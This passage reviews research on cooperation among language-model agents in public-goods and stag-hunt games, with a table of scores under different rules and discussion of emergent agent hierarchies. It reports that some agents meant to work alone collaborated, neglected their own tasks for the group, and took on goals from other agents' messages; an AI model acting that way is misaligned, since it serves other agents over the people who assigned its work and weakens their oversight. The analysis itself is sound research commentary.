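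Tewolde and colleagues' most useful comparison is between two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasoned at length and one that answered directly. Both defected, so a model can free-ride without reasoning at length first. They speculate that newer models without a reasoning mode have still learned from text that reasoning models wrote, which would make the defection an effect of training. A simpler explanation is that the models followed instructions, because the prompt told agents to maximise their own points, and contributing always lowers those points in a one-off public-goods game.

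The researchers then kept that instruction and changed the rules. The scores below are averaged over the four games and run from 0 if everyone defects to 1 if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the score after simulated selection, in which better-scoring models became more common.

| Rules | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One-off game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
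| New partners, with a record of their past choices | 0.32 | not tested |
| New partners, with records of their past partners as well | 0.23 | not tested |
| A mediator that can act for those who delegate to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Binding contracts for payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Under mediation, an agent can hand its decision to a mediator that cooperates only if the others delegate too. This removes the risk of being the only one to contribute. A contract can make defectors compensate cooperators, which works much like a fine. Neither mechanism requires agents to care about the group, and the models mostly gave their own gain as the reason for cooperating.

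The selection results add to the evidence that incentives matter more than a model's initial inclinations. Selection eliminated the few cooperators from the one-off games, but favoured cooperation once it earned higher rewards. However, selection only changes how common each model is, so it doesn't show what the models would learn if they trained under these rules. The researchers also enforced the agreements themselves, as with a punishment fund.

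Reputation had a weaker effect, partly because agents often defected against partners with no record. In a separate stag hunt, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to settle on the stag. Contracts didn't solve this for GPT-4o or the small Qwen model, for which they may have been too complicated.

### Teamwork beyond the assigned team

Agents can also organise themselves without further training. According to Zarov and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) describes a hundred-agent team that had only messaging tools. About a dozen helpers came to lead the others on tasks that involved writing machine-checkable mathematics, but the same model formed no such hierarchy on another task. This is good evidence that models can divide work to suit a task, but an agent can take a useful place in a hierarchy without being willing to sacrifice anything for the team.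 Scores also rose more slowly as teams grew, which could reflect idling, duplicated work or too little for extra agents to do.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents meant to work alone sometimes found ways to collaborate, a behaviour OpenAI believes carried over from multi-agent training. Some agents also worked for the group at the expense of their own tasks. One hypothesis is that rewards for group success had taught them to give up their own score when others gained more. Alternatively, they may have adopted goals from other agents' messages, which OpenAI also saw happen.

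Zarov and colleagues' results give the group-reward hypothesis only limited support. Their model became more helpful to teammates during training, but it became less likely to rely on others in the stag hunt and gave almost nothing to the pool that benefited both teams. A better test would compare a team-trained model with one trained alone on the same tasks. Both would have a chance to help another agent when doing so lowered their own score and no message prompted them to help.
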